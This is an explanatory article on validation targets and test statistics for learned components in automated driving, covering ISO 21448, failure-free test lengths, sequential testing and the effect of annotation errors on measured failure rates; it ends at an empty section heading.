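# How far testing can reduce uncertainty about machine-learning systems: validation targets and their limits

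## What a validation target is

In road-vehicle safety engineering, a validation target specifies how much testing a developer must complete, and with what result, to argue that a system's remaining risk is acceptable. It can be a distance, such as millions of kilometres driven without a hazardous event, or a number of hours or parking manoeuvres. Validation targets matter most for systems with learned components, because developers have few other ways to show how often these systems go wrong.

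### Why learned components need test statistics

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. To build a pedestrian detector for a car, for example, people mark the pedestrians in a large collection of images, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, often millions of them, until the network's output agrees with the marks. No line of the resulting software contains the rule for what counts as a pedestrian.

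A reviewer of ordinary software can check the code against a written requirement. The pedestrian detector has no readable rule to check. It also has no complete requirement, which would have to describe in advance how a pedestrian looks at eighty metres, in rain, half hidden by a van, pushing a bicycle or wearing a carnival costume. If engineers could write that description, they would hardly need to train a network. Small changes in the input can also flip the output, so a correct answer on one image doesn't guarantee a correct answer on a very similar one. Developers can and do inspect the training data and add monitors that catch implausible outputs, but a claim about how *often* the detector fails has to rest on failures counted in tests.

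Gauerhof, Munk and Burton (2018), in *Structuring Validation Targets of a Machine Learning Function Applied to Automated Driving*, made an early attempt to include validation targets in a safety argument. They wrote a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for a pedestrian detector. They started from the premise that a vehicle free of internal faults can still behave in ways its designers did not intend, because the environment is unpredictable and the learned function is uncertain. Their argument addresses, among other problems, the "semantic gap" between what people expect of a function and the requirements that engineers manage to write down.

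### The vocabulary of ISO 21448

The standard definitions come from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). It covers vehicles that behave dangerously even though everything works as built, because the specification is incomplete or the technology is not capable enough. Its introduction names machine learning as a case where this problem is particularly important. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error.

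The standard also carries some legal weight. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, point out that the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires auditors to be competent in ISO 21448, and that German law accepts compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment. ("SOTIF" is the usual abbreviation for safety of the intended functionality.)

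In this vocabulary, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and residual risk is what remains after all safety measures are in place. An **acceptance criterion** is a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk", for example one accident per so many kilometres. A **validation target** is a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met", and ISO gives the example of an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The criterion concerns real use and stays the same whatever test method a developer picks, while the target concerns a test. Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2022), in *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets*, describe the target as the testing effort, in hours or representative miles, that a developer needs to ensure that the criteria are met.

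One criterion can require several targets. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers break a global criterion into targets for different types of scenario and try to meet those targets in simulation, on a test track or on the road.

Such a test counts instances of **hazardous behaviour**, a term ISO 21448 uses throughout without defining. Putze and colleagues found that a definition pieced together from the surrounding terms would be circular, because those terms already depend on hazardous behaviour. They instead start from harm and define hazardous behaviour as any behaviour of the function, including an omission, that can lead to a potential source of harm. In their example, a truck ahead carries plates of ice on its roof, and the automated car, which can observe the truck's load only poorly, keeps its normal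 distance. Keeping that distance is the hazardous behaviour, although injury follows only if the ice falls.

The ice on the roof is the **triggering condition**, the circumstance that activates a weakness of the system and starts the chain. ISO's example is a highway road sign that an emergency-braking system mistakes for a vehicle, which makes the car brake unnecessarily. A triggering condition need not make the outcome worse. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that rain makes a car more likely to brake too weakly, but braking too weakly leads to a collision whether or not it is raining. The number of hazardous behaviours counted in a test therefore depends heavily on how much rain the test included.

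The weather, roads and speeds that belong in the test depend on the **operational design domain** (ODD), the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". A motorway assistant, for example, has no validation target for city traffic. Narrowing the domain can therefore make a target easier, but the system then does less.

ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether anyone has identified them and whether they are hazardous for the system in question, which gives four areas:

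| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The system copes, and engineers can confirm it with specific tests | Engineers can reproduce the scenario, measure the risk and change the system |
| **Unknown** | A gap in knowledge that does no harm | Nobody can write a test case, because nobody has thought of the scenario |

Development moves scenarios between these areas. Exploration turns unknown scenarios into known ones, and a change to the system can turn a hazardous scenario into a harmless one. No one can prove that the lower right-hand cell is empty, and the standard requires evidence that the risk from it also stays within the acceptance criteria. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the standard recommends real-world exploration and long-term fleet testing for this purpose.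 Distance matters here because a long drive on representative roads meets scenarios at roughly the rate customers will, whether or not an engineer has listed them. Betschinske and colleagues call the average risk that such a drive estimates *macroscopic* and the risk in one particular scenario *microscopic*. A car's macroscopic risk can still be unknown after the car has passed every scenario on a list.

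### The emergency-braking example

The standard's annexes contain a worked example for automatic emergency braking, which brakes by itself when it predicts a collision. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct the example step by step.

A validation target begins with a hazardous behaviour, such as unintended braking, in which the system detects an obstacle that is not there, the car slows sharply, and the driver behind may run into it. Under ISO 21448, engineers may drop a hazardous behaviour from the analysis if each hazard it creates is generally controllable or generally harmless. Rear-end collisions are neither, so unintended braking stays in the analysis. Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, objects to this yes-or-no filter. ISO 26262 grades severity and controllability and also considers exposure, which is how often a vehicle is in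 a situation where the behaviour could do damage. ISO 21448 does not use these grades or consider exposure at this step, without a general reason why the simpler scheme should be enough.

Next, the developer needs a benchmark, something to compare the risk with. The example uses human driving: unintended braking by the system must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by people. Traffic statistics supply the number. If all vehicles in a market together drive a distance *M* per year and have *A* rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

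B = M / A

Suppose, with invented round figures, that vehicles cover 500 billion kilometres a year and have 100,000 rear-end collisions. Then *B* is 5 million kilometres. Such statistics are never exact, so the example uses the upper end of the plausible range for *M* and the lower end for *A*. Both choices increase *B* and make the requirement on the system stricter. A safety factor greater than one makes it stricter still. With a factor of 2, the acceptance criterion becomes at most one unintended braking per 10 million kilometres. A second factor, smaller than one, adjusts for collisions in the statistics that followed justified braking by a human driver.

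The benchmark is less precise than the arithmetic makes it look. It compares needless brakings with collisions, although many needless brakings only annoy the driver behind, so it is stricter than necessary. But it also counts every rear-end collision that people cause, and emergency braking cannot prevent all of them, so it overstates the system's benefit. Betschinske and colleagues note both problems, which may not cancel out.

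Madala and colleagues raise a more basic problem with benchmarks built on crash averages, which often ignore the operational design domain and the characteristics of the drivers. In their worked example, accounting for these factors changes the results drastically. A national average, for example, mixes motorways with city streets and careful drivers with drunk ones, while the system under test may operate only on motorways.

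### Where the benchmark comes from

Human rear-end collisions are one possible yardstick among many, and the choice is partly a moral one. ISO 21448 lists several rationales on which a developer may base it:

- *At least as good as today's system* (often GAMAB, from the French) means that a new system may carry no more overall risk than comparable systems already in use.
- *Positive risk balance* asks that the system prevent more harm than it causes.
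- *As low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP) obliges the developer to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.
- *Minimal endogenous mortality* starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die of natural causes, and allows a technical system to add only a small fraction to it.

The braking example includes no rationale. Betschinske and colleagues read it as a positive risk balance, since a system meant to prevent rear-end collisions should not cause more of them than it could prevent. A developer who started from minimal endogenous mortality would use death rates instead of collision counts and could arrive at a quite different number for the same brake, and testing cannot determine which number is right.

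The remaining step is to derive the validation target from the criterion. The developer chooses a test method, a statistical model of how the events occur, and a confidence level, which is one minus the probability that a system exactly at the limit of acceptability would pass by luck. For driving on public roads, the target is the distance that the car must cover, in the simplest version without a single unintended braking. The annex calls this the "real-world driving requirement". The formula for it has only two inputs, the criterion and the confidence level, and neither describes the route. Madala and colleagues criticise validation targets for lacking minimum requirements on the scenarios that the distance must include. Ten million kilometres on an empty motorway would satisfy the formula but prove very little, so the developer has to argue separately that the test routes cover the relevant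 situations.

### Three meanings of "reducing"

Engineers and managers talk about reducing uncertainty, test effort and risk without clearly distinguishing the three.

Running more tests on an unchanged system narrows the range of failure rates that fit the results. A true rate of one unintended braking per million kilometres is still quite plausible after one million kilometres without any, but not after fifty million. More tests reduce only the uncertainty that comes from the finite number of tests.

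Betschinske and colleagues use "test reduction" to mean reaching the same level of confidence with less effort. A developer might split the criterion into parts that are quicker to test, choose harder routes and correct the results for that choice, or move some of the driving into simulation. The researchers examined a series of such approaches and found that all had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

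A developer can also shorten the test by weakening the claim, accepting either a lower confidence level or a smaller safety factor. ISO 21448 requires a safety factor of at least 1 but prescribes no confidence level, and its example uses 67 per cent. Betschinske and colleagues found nobody in the literature who openly proposes lowering either one to reduce testing, and they warn that others could interpret an unjustified reduction as negligence.

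Suppose a supplier of emergency brakes reports that it has "reduced the required test distance by three quarters". If the criterion is one unintended braking per 10 million kilometres, a test at 99 per cent confidence takes about 46 million kilometres without an event, and a test at 67 per cent takes about 11 million. The supplier may have shortened the test with a valid, more efficient method, in which case the carmaker's evidence is as strong as before. Or it may have lowered the confidence level from 99 to 67 per cent, in which case the chance that a brake exactly at the limit passes by luck rises from one in a hundred to one in three. The supplier's statement would be true in both cases. Neither change alters the brake, so drivers will experience as many unintended brakings as they would have after the longer test.

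Testing measures a failure rate but does not lower it. Only a change to the system does that, such as a better sensor, a retrained network or a restriction on where the function may operate. Tests help bring about such changes. In the braking example, an unintended braking before the end of the distance means the car has failed, and depending on how severe the event could have been, the developer must modify the system and begin a new test. The developer may not keep driving until the average looks better, because that would give a bad system extra chances to pass.

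A change that improves the measured number may not make the vehicle safer. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) studied learned detectors that find cars in laser-scanner data. Their target limits the share of wrong detections among those the detector accepts, averaged over the recorded frames, and the detector can meet it by rejecting every detection that is too uncertain. They chose a rejection threshold under one condition, such as clear weather, and applied it unchanged under another, such as rain. Where the threshold still met the frame-averaged limit under the new condition, it did so by rejecting most of the correct detections as well. By their definition, a frame in which the detector accepts nothing contains no wrong detections, so a detector that reported almost no cars would satisfy the target. Each correct detection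 it rejects is a real car missing from the data the vehicle uses to plan its path. For every target met, Patel and Jung therefore also report the share of correct detections that the detector kept.

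## How much testing a target demands

The formula used to calculate the test distance in the braking example also works for hours of operation and, with a slight change, for single demands on a system, such as an order to shut down a reactor. The required testing time ranges from a few months to several hundred thousand years, depending on how rarely the event in question is allowed to occur.

### The failure-free formula

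Suppose the criterion permits at most *A* hazardous events per hour, and the developer plans to run the system for τ hours and pass it only if no event occurs. If the test is divided into *n* short slices, a system exactly at the limit has an event in any one slice with probability *Aτ/n*, so it has no event in the whole test with probability (1 − *Aτ/n*)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−*Aτ*), the zero-event term of the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when they happen independently and at a constant average rate.

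The developer wants such a lucky pass to have a probability of at most α, which is one minus the confidence level. Setting e^(−*Aτ*) equal to α and solving for τ gives

τ = −ln(α) / A

At 95 per cent confidence −ln(α) is 3.0, and at 99 per cent it is 4.6, so the test lasts 3.0 or 4.6 times the shortest average interval between events that the criterion permits. Systems worse than the limit are even less likely to pass, so their chance of passing by luck is no more than α.

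| Highest acceptable rate per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% | Failure-free hours at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 (4 months) | 4,610 (6 months) |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 (3.4 years) | 46,100 (5.3 years) |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) | 461,000 (53 years) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (342 years) | 4.6 million (525 years) |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,420 years) | 46 million (5,250 years) |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,200 years) | 461 million (52,500 years) |
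| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion (525,000 years) |

The years are for one copy of the system running continuously. A hundred copies would cut 342 years to about three and a half. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) puts the practical limit for measuring software failure rates at about 10⁻⁴, near the top of the table.

Testers count demands instead of hours for a system that acts only when called on. If each demand fails with probability *p*, the system handles *n* demands without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when sensor readings become dangerous. The design requirement was at most one failure per thousand demands, which was modest because the reactor also had a simpler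 backup system without software. By the formula, 99 per cent confidence requires 4,603 demands without a failure. The utility company volunteered to run 5,000 on a simulator, as evidence separate from the licensing process.

### What the formula assumes

Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out. Rushby explains that a faulty program always fails when circumstances activate the fault, and that those circumstances occur with some probability. The rate therefore depends on both the program and its environment, and a tester can measure it only by choosing test cases with the same probabilities as in real operation.

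Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, doubt that the failure rate stays constant. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it will fail the next day. The formula puts the failure rate for that record below one in about 11,700 hours, at 95 per cent confidence. A defender of the formula can correctly reply that the test period was unrepresentative, since real use includes leap days, but this helps only a tester who has already thought of the date. Daniels and Tudor also deny that running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, because the short runs give no confidence that the software will survive its second hour. The division by a hundred copies above depends on that equivalence.

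The independence of events matters just as much. In *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017) assume it for road vehicles on the grounds that hazardous events are very rare and arise from the randomness of traffic. But rare events can still come in bursts. If low sun makes a car brake needlessly five times in one evening and then not again for months, there are a fifth as many bursts as events. A car exactly at the limit would then pass the 95 per cent test about 55 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

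Morton and colleagues also use a model in which testing is spread uniformly over the operational design domain, and they warn that favouring some scenarios can lead to wrong conclusions. And someone has to notice every failure. If the recording equipment catches only half of the hazardous events, a record with no failures supports a claim only half as strong, and the developer must double the exposure to support the original claim. In the reactor case, the parties agreed that they could correctly judge whether the software had handled each demand. With the pedestrian detector, a miss can be noticed only if a person or another sensor saw the pedestrian.

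Standards bodies disagree about whether these assumptions are good enough. According to Daniels and Tudor, the aviation guideline DO-178C does not allow engineers to derive failure rates from software levels or use such rates as they would hardware rates. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing, and one of its annexes has a table of failure-free hours and demands that follows from the same formula. Daniels and Tudor side with DO-178C and want evidence from the development process instead. Learned components offer little of that evidence, so their developers have more reason to examine each assumption than to drop the statistics.

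### Confidence and the chance of passing

Test length depends more on the target failure rate than on the confidence required. A target rate ten times lower makes the test ten times as long, but raising confidence from 90 to 99 per cent only doubles the length, and going from 99 to 99.9 per cent increases it by another half.

Betschinske and colleagues write that raising the confidence level from ISO's 67 per cent to 99 per cent multiplies the required distance by 4.6. The formula gives about 4.15, because −ln(0.33) is 1.11, not 1. A factor of 4.6 fits a starting level of 63 per cent. A note in the standard's forerunner (ISO, 2019) gives 63 per cent as the confidence level at which the required exposure equals one average interval, 1/*A*. The discrepancy is small and changes none of their conclusions.

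The confidence level limits how often a bad system passes, but developers also care how often a good one does. If the true rate is *R*, the system gets through the failure-free test with probability

α^(R/A)

At 95 per cent confidence, a system twice as safe as the criterion requires has about a 22 per cent chance of passing, and one ten times as safe has about a 74 per cent chance. To have a 90 per cent chance, a system must be 28 times as safe, or 44 times as safe at 99 per cent confidence. If a developer plans only for the distance in the first table, a system that just meets the criterion will probably fail.

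Permitting a failure or two makes the test longer but kinder to good systems. The developer adds up the Poisson probabilities for zero to *k* events and chooses the exposure at which the sum equals α:

| Failures permitted | Exposure at 95% | Exposure at 99% | Twice as safe: passes at 95% | Ten times as safe: passes at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/A | 4.6/A | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7/A | 6.6/A | 31% | 92% |
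| 2 | 6.3/A | 8.4/A | 39% | 97% |

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, a test that permits one failure takes 4.7 million hours, and a test that permits two takes 6.3 million. A system with a failure rate exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing either test, the same chance it has of passing a test that permits no failures. The developer has to choose among the three tests before testing begins.

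So far the burden of proof has been on the developer, because the test starts from the hypothesis that the system is too dangerous and the data must overturn it. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) also considers the opposite starting point, in which the system counts as acceptable until the data overturn that.<br>

The example in *Pass-Fail Criteria* sets the acceptable rate of severe outcomes, *A*, at 10⁻⁷ per test, based on fatal crashes in Britain. If a vehicle has one severe outcome in a million tests, its observed rate is ten times the acceptable one. But a vehicle exactly at the limit would have at least one severe outcome in a million tests about 10 per cent of the time, so under a presumption of safety and the usual 5 per cent threshold, the vehicle passes. If the developer had to show that the vehicle was safe, it would have needed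 30 million tests without a severe outcome to pass. When the number of tests is small compared with 1/*A*, the result depends almost entirely on the choice of starting hypothesis.

### Butler and Finelli on very low rates

The best-known very low target, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, comes from aviation. Rushby reconstructs it from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours. If ten subsystems each have ten ways to fail catastrophically, and none of these hundred failures should occur in the life of the fleet, the rate of each must be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

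Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated what it would take to measure such a number. Their example is even stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. For a system that exactly meets this requirement, the expected time until the first failure is:

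| Copies on test | Expected duration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. A single failure is also weak evidence. In their appendix, a test that stops at the first failure and wrongly rejects a good system 5 per cent of the time would wrongly accept a system ten times worse more than half the time. Reducing wrong acceptances to about 1 per cent requires waiting for three failures, which takes 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

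The developer may be able to learn something from the bugs found during testing. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to the failure rates of successive versions of a program as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolates the curve to the version after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli tried this on data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected from six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 at the first stage to 0.00077 at the sixth, and a straight line fitted the logarithms of the probabilities reasonably well.

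At ten inputs per second, the ten-hour requirement amounts to a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the line is extended that far, it reaches the goal after 23 bugs have been removed. But bug 23 would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so programmers would have to wait some 340,000 years to find that bug alone. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. All these figures rest on the generous assumption that the line stays straight across eleven orders of magnitude for which there are no data.

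Faster testing looks more promising. If *R* is the time needed to test one input, *K* the number of inputs per hour in real use, *t* the length of the mission in hours and *P* the permitted failure probability for the mission, the expected test time is approximately

D = R K t / P

The product *Kt* is the number of inputs in one mission. A system that receives few inputs may fail more often per input and still meet its requirement. With a tenth of a second per test and the same ten-hour requirement, Butler and Finelli obtained:

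| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

So testing could, in principle, demonstrate extreme reliability in little more than a year for a system that makes one decision a day. Butler and Finelli give reasons to distrust the lower rows. The application fixes *K*, so testers cannot choose a lower value. A flight-control computer, for example, needs ten or more inputs per second. Slower systems usually do more computation per input, so *R* grows as *K* shrinks. Testers must also decide whether each output was correct, which can take much longer than producing it. This checking is especially slow for learned components when people have to supply the correct answers by hand.

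### After a failed test

If a failure ends the reactor test, Littlewood and Wright explain, the regulator will not license the software with a known fault, however good the statistics. The programmers have to remove the fault, and the regulator then counts only the failure-free operation since the repair. Daniels and Tudor justify this by pointing out that ten thousand hours without a failure are good evidence, whereas anyone would expect more failures from a program that had failed ten times in that period, even if each fault had been repaired and no known defects remained.

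Restarting the same test from zero after each repair can be too lenient. A system exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing each 95 per cent test, so if the repairs achieve nothing, it will more likely than not have passed by the fourteenth attempt. Littlewood and Wright instead increase the required total with the number of failures. For the reactor software, their rule requires 4,602 demands with no failure, 6,635 with one and 8,402 with two. These figures assume a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally plausible before testing. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired software must complete another 5,635 demands, more than the original test, but if it comes on the last demand, 2,033 are enough. The rule gives the new version some credit for the old version's successes and does not account for the possibility that the repair introduces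 a new fault.

A developer may instead want to leave the system unchanged and drive further. Suppose the developer planned a failure-free test of 3.0/*A*, and one failure occurs. The developer extends the test to 4.7/*A*, where the table permits one failure, and if a second occurs, to 6.3/*A*, where it permits two. Each length is valid if chosen in advance. Using them one after another gives a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit three chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 per cent to 7.6 and then to 9.4. If the developer could keep extending the test indefinitely, the system would in theory pass eventually. Statisticians call this problem optional stopping.

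Continuing can also be a bad bet for the developer. Morton and colleagues model the decision with a reward of weight η for reaching the required confidence and a penalty of weight 1 − η for each hazardous event during testing. After *K* events in *N* tests, a developer who looks only one planning period ahead should never schedule more than

η/(1 − η) × N/K

further tests. With η at 0.9, two events in a hundred tests leave room for at most 450 more, and ten events for at most 90.

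### Sequential tests

Some tests let the developer look at the data continuously. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, compares two hypothetical systems, for example one exactly at the limit and one ten times as safe. The developer keeps calculating how many times more probable the results are for the safer system. In this example, the ratio grows while no events occur and drops by a factor of ten with each event. The system passes if the ratio rises above an upper threshold and fails if it falls below a lower one. Testing continues while the ratio is between the two.

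If the thresholds are set for a 5 per cent risk of passing a system at the limit and a 10 per cent risk of failing one that is ten times as safe, then by Wald's formulas a run passes after 3.2/*A* with no events, 5.8/*A* with one and 8.3/*A* with two. Each of these is longer than the corresponding fixed test in the table, but the developer need not decide in advance how many events to permit, and an event late in the test no longer makes the earlier testing useless. Betschinske and colleagues see this as the main benefit, rather than a shorter minimum distance.

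No test that only counts events can pass a clean run sooner than the failure-free formula. If a rule passed systems after a clean run shorter than −ln(α)/*A*, a system at the limit would pass with a probability greater than α, the most the rule is supposed to allow. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that Wald's test could pass a clean run sooner than the formula at 99 per cent confidence if the tester accepted a risk of more than about 92 per cent of failing a good system. This exception arises because Wald's thresholds are approximations, which become poor when the accepted risk is so large.

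Both hypothetical systems must be at least as safe as the criterion demands. Betschinske and colleagues examined an earlier proposal for driver-assistance systems that compared a barely acceptable system with a worse one. The proposal required less driving, but it no longer kept the chance of passing an unacceptable system at or below α. As the safety levels of the two systems get closer together, however, the required distance grows without limit.

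More recent methods make the guarantee exact. In *Safe Testing* (2019), each batch of data yields a number that measures the evidence against the starting hypothesis, and the tester multiplies the numbers from successive batches. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, whatever rule the tester uses to decide whether to collect another batch. For the comparison with a system ten times as safe, a run without failures passes after 3.3/*A*, so the freedom to stop or continue at will requires about 11 per cent more testing than the failure-free formula. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) applies the same kind of guarantee to learned software that follows an object through a video. The test can signal a tracking failure at any moment, and the probability that it ever raises a false alarm stays below α.

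All of these methods combine results from before and after an event only if the system has not changed. That suits a developer who can tolerate occasional needless braking and leave the software as it is. If an event is serious enough to force a repair, the earlier test hours apply to the old version, and a sequential test cannot count them.

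## Which uncertainty more data removes

The formulas for test length hold only if each test is independent of the others, someone judges its outcome correctly, and the test conditions match real use. All three assumptions are doubtful for learned components. If one fails, a longer test of the same kind can make the developer more confident in a wrong estimate.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works through an example with a stop-sign detector. The dangerous failure is a miss, in which the detector reports no stop sign when there is one and gives no warning that it may be wrong. The target is at most 2 misses per 1,000 signs, at a confidence level of 99.99 per cent. The detector meets this target if it misses the sign in fewer than 149 of 100,000 representative and correctly labelled images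 of stop signs on German public streets.

A detector exactly at the limit would miss 200 on average, so the test keeps a margin of about 50 against luck. This margin reflects sampling uncertainty, and it becomes relatively smaller as the test grows. The same calculation for other test sizes gives:

| Images | Misses permitted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 148 | 0.15% |
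| 1 million | about 1,835 | 0.18% |

A detector that really misses 0.17 per cent of signs is good enough, but it would fail the test with 100,000 images about 95 per cent of the time. It would almost always pass the test with a million. Here more data does just what a developer hopes for. Other sources of uncertainty respond differently:

| Source | In the stop-sign example | More tests of the same kind | Better tests | A changed system |
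|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A low count of misses may be luck | Reduce it | Can reduce it with less effort | Does not reduce it |
| Ambiguous input | A distant red smudge may be a sign or an advertisement | Do not reduce it | Can measure it | A sharper camera or second sensor reduces it |
| Wrong labels | An annotator overlooked the sign | Do not reduce it | Careful relabelling reduces it | Does not reduce it |
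| Mismatch with real use | Most test images show daylight, but the car often drives at night | Do not reduce it | Representative images reduce it | Restricting the car to daytime reduces it |
| Use outside the intended scope | The car crosses into France | Do not reduce it | Usage data show how often it happens | A position check that switches the function off reduces it |

### Reducible and inherent uncertainty

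Textbooks usually divide uncertainty into epistemic (reducible) uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the situation. Of the sources in the table, only ambiguous input is aleatoric. The rest are epistemic, but running more tests of the same kind reduces only the sampling uncertainty. The label "reducible" is therefore a poor guide to spending a test budget, because it doesn't specify what kind of knowledge is missing.

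Even when a failure rate is known exactly, some uncertainty about the next event remains. Testing on a million images can establish that a detector misses 1.7 signs per 1,000, but not whether it will miss the next one. As with ordinary software, the randomness comes from which input arrives next, in this case which road image.

Disagreement among annotators can be used to measure ambiguity. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had at least 11 people classify each object in four image collections and recorded the share of votes for each class. They treat the disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty. In their earlier study, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), the 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability that an object was a pedestrian was 0.41 wide on average with 11 answers per object, and 0.24 in the final labels, with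 about 48 answers. The additional answers show more precisely how divided people are, but they don't settle what the object is.

Which uncertainty counts as inherent depends on the sensor. KITTI, a widely used collection of street scenes, combines camera images with laser-scanner data. *AutoVDC* (2025) reports that KITTI includes labels for objects that are almost completely hidden in the camera image, although they may be present in the 3D data. A system with only a camera cannot find such an object however closely it analyses the image, but the same uncertainty may be easy to remove for a system that also has a scanner. Waiting can also help, because a sign that is a smudge at eighty metres may be legible at thirty.

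Label ambiguity also depends on the task. KITTI has separate classes for pedestrians, seated people and cyclists, so someone standing astride a bicycle is hard to label. The distinction does not matter for a car that must brake for all three, so its developer can remove the ambiguity by merging the classes, without collecting new images.

### When labels are wrong more often than the detector

If the target is one error in 100,000 images and annotators mislabel one image in 1,000, a million images will contain about 1,000 wrong labels, while a detector exactly at the target will make about 10 real errors. Even a perfect detector would appear to fail about 1,000 times. With ten million images, there would be about 10,000 wrong labels and 100 real errors, so the ratio would still be 100 to 1. Adding images labeled by the same annotators mostly improves the estimate of the annotators' error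 rate.

Re-examining the thousand or so images on which the detector and the label disagree removes most of the false alarms and takes far less work than checking a million. But if the reviewers are wrong in one case in 100, about 10 label errors will still be counted as failures, as many as there are real failures.

Worse, this review misses any image where the detector and the label are wrong in the same way. If the detector repeats only 1 per cent of the annotators' 1,000 mistakes, it has 10 more failures that go undetected, and its true failure rate is twice the measured one. The share could easily be higher. Kläs and colleagues point out that models commonly get hard-to-label images wrong too, and a detector trained on labels with the same omissions may learn to reproduce them.

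Evidence from KITTI suggests that this is a practical problem. In 2025, Penquitt and colleagues relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 of its images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Even when they counted only clear cases of a minimum size, they found 206 pedestrians that the original annotators had overlooked or boxed inaccurately, about 18 per cent of the total. They also checked how many label errors a reviewer could find by looking only where a detector reported a person. Of 330 errors, one detector led to 260 and another to 186, which left 44 per cent unfound. With no minimum size, the unfound share rose as high as 66 per cent.

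A wider search finds more label errors. In the 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues reviewed every unmatched proposal from a newer detector, however doubtful, and recovered at least 98 per cent of the known label errors in each collection. Only 0.4 to 2 per cent of the proposals were real label errors, so a reviewer would have to check roughly 50 to 250 proposals to find one. The recovery rate also covers only known errors. The original KITTI labels lack 41.5 per cent of all visible objects, partly because the annotators deliberately left some regions unlabelled, and the new labels still lack 11.6 per cent.

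In the 2025 study, low-quality relabelling added more errors than it removed. The quickest procedure asked 11 people one question about each box, took about 38 seconds of their combined time per box, and introduced several hundred new errors. The most careful procedure took about 125 seconds per box.

These errors affect absolute scores more than comparisons between models. Penquitt and colleagues found that the ranking of detectors mostly survived the relabelling. KITTI was an exception. A detector trained on its original labels dropped from 74.7 to 26.7 points out of 100, while one that had not been tuned to them rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. A validation target concerns an absolute rate, so stable rankings are little evidence that a model meets it.

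Kläs and colleagues account for label errors by assuming the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a miss. They therefore subtract the label-error rate from the target. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the detector must miss fewer than 64 of the 100,000 signs to pass, instead of fewer than 149. If one in 500 is wrong, the subtraction leaves nothing of the target, and no test result is good enough.

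This correction fits best when the test set includes images labelled as having no stop sign. If testers keep only images with a stop-sign label, as in the example, the set excludes the signs that annotators overlooked. Those signs are probably small or half-hidden, so detecting signs in the test is easier than detecting them on the road. Subtracting a label-error rate measured on the remaining images does not correct for that difference.

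### Records that are correct but incomplete

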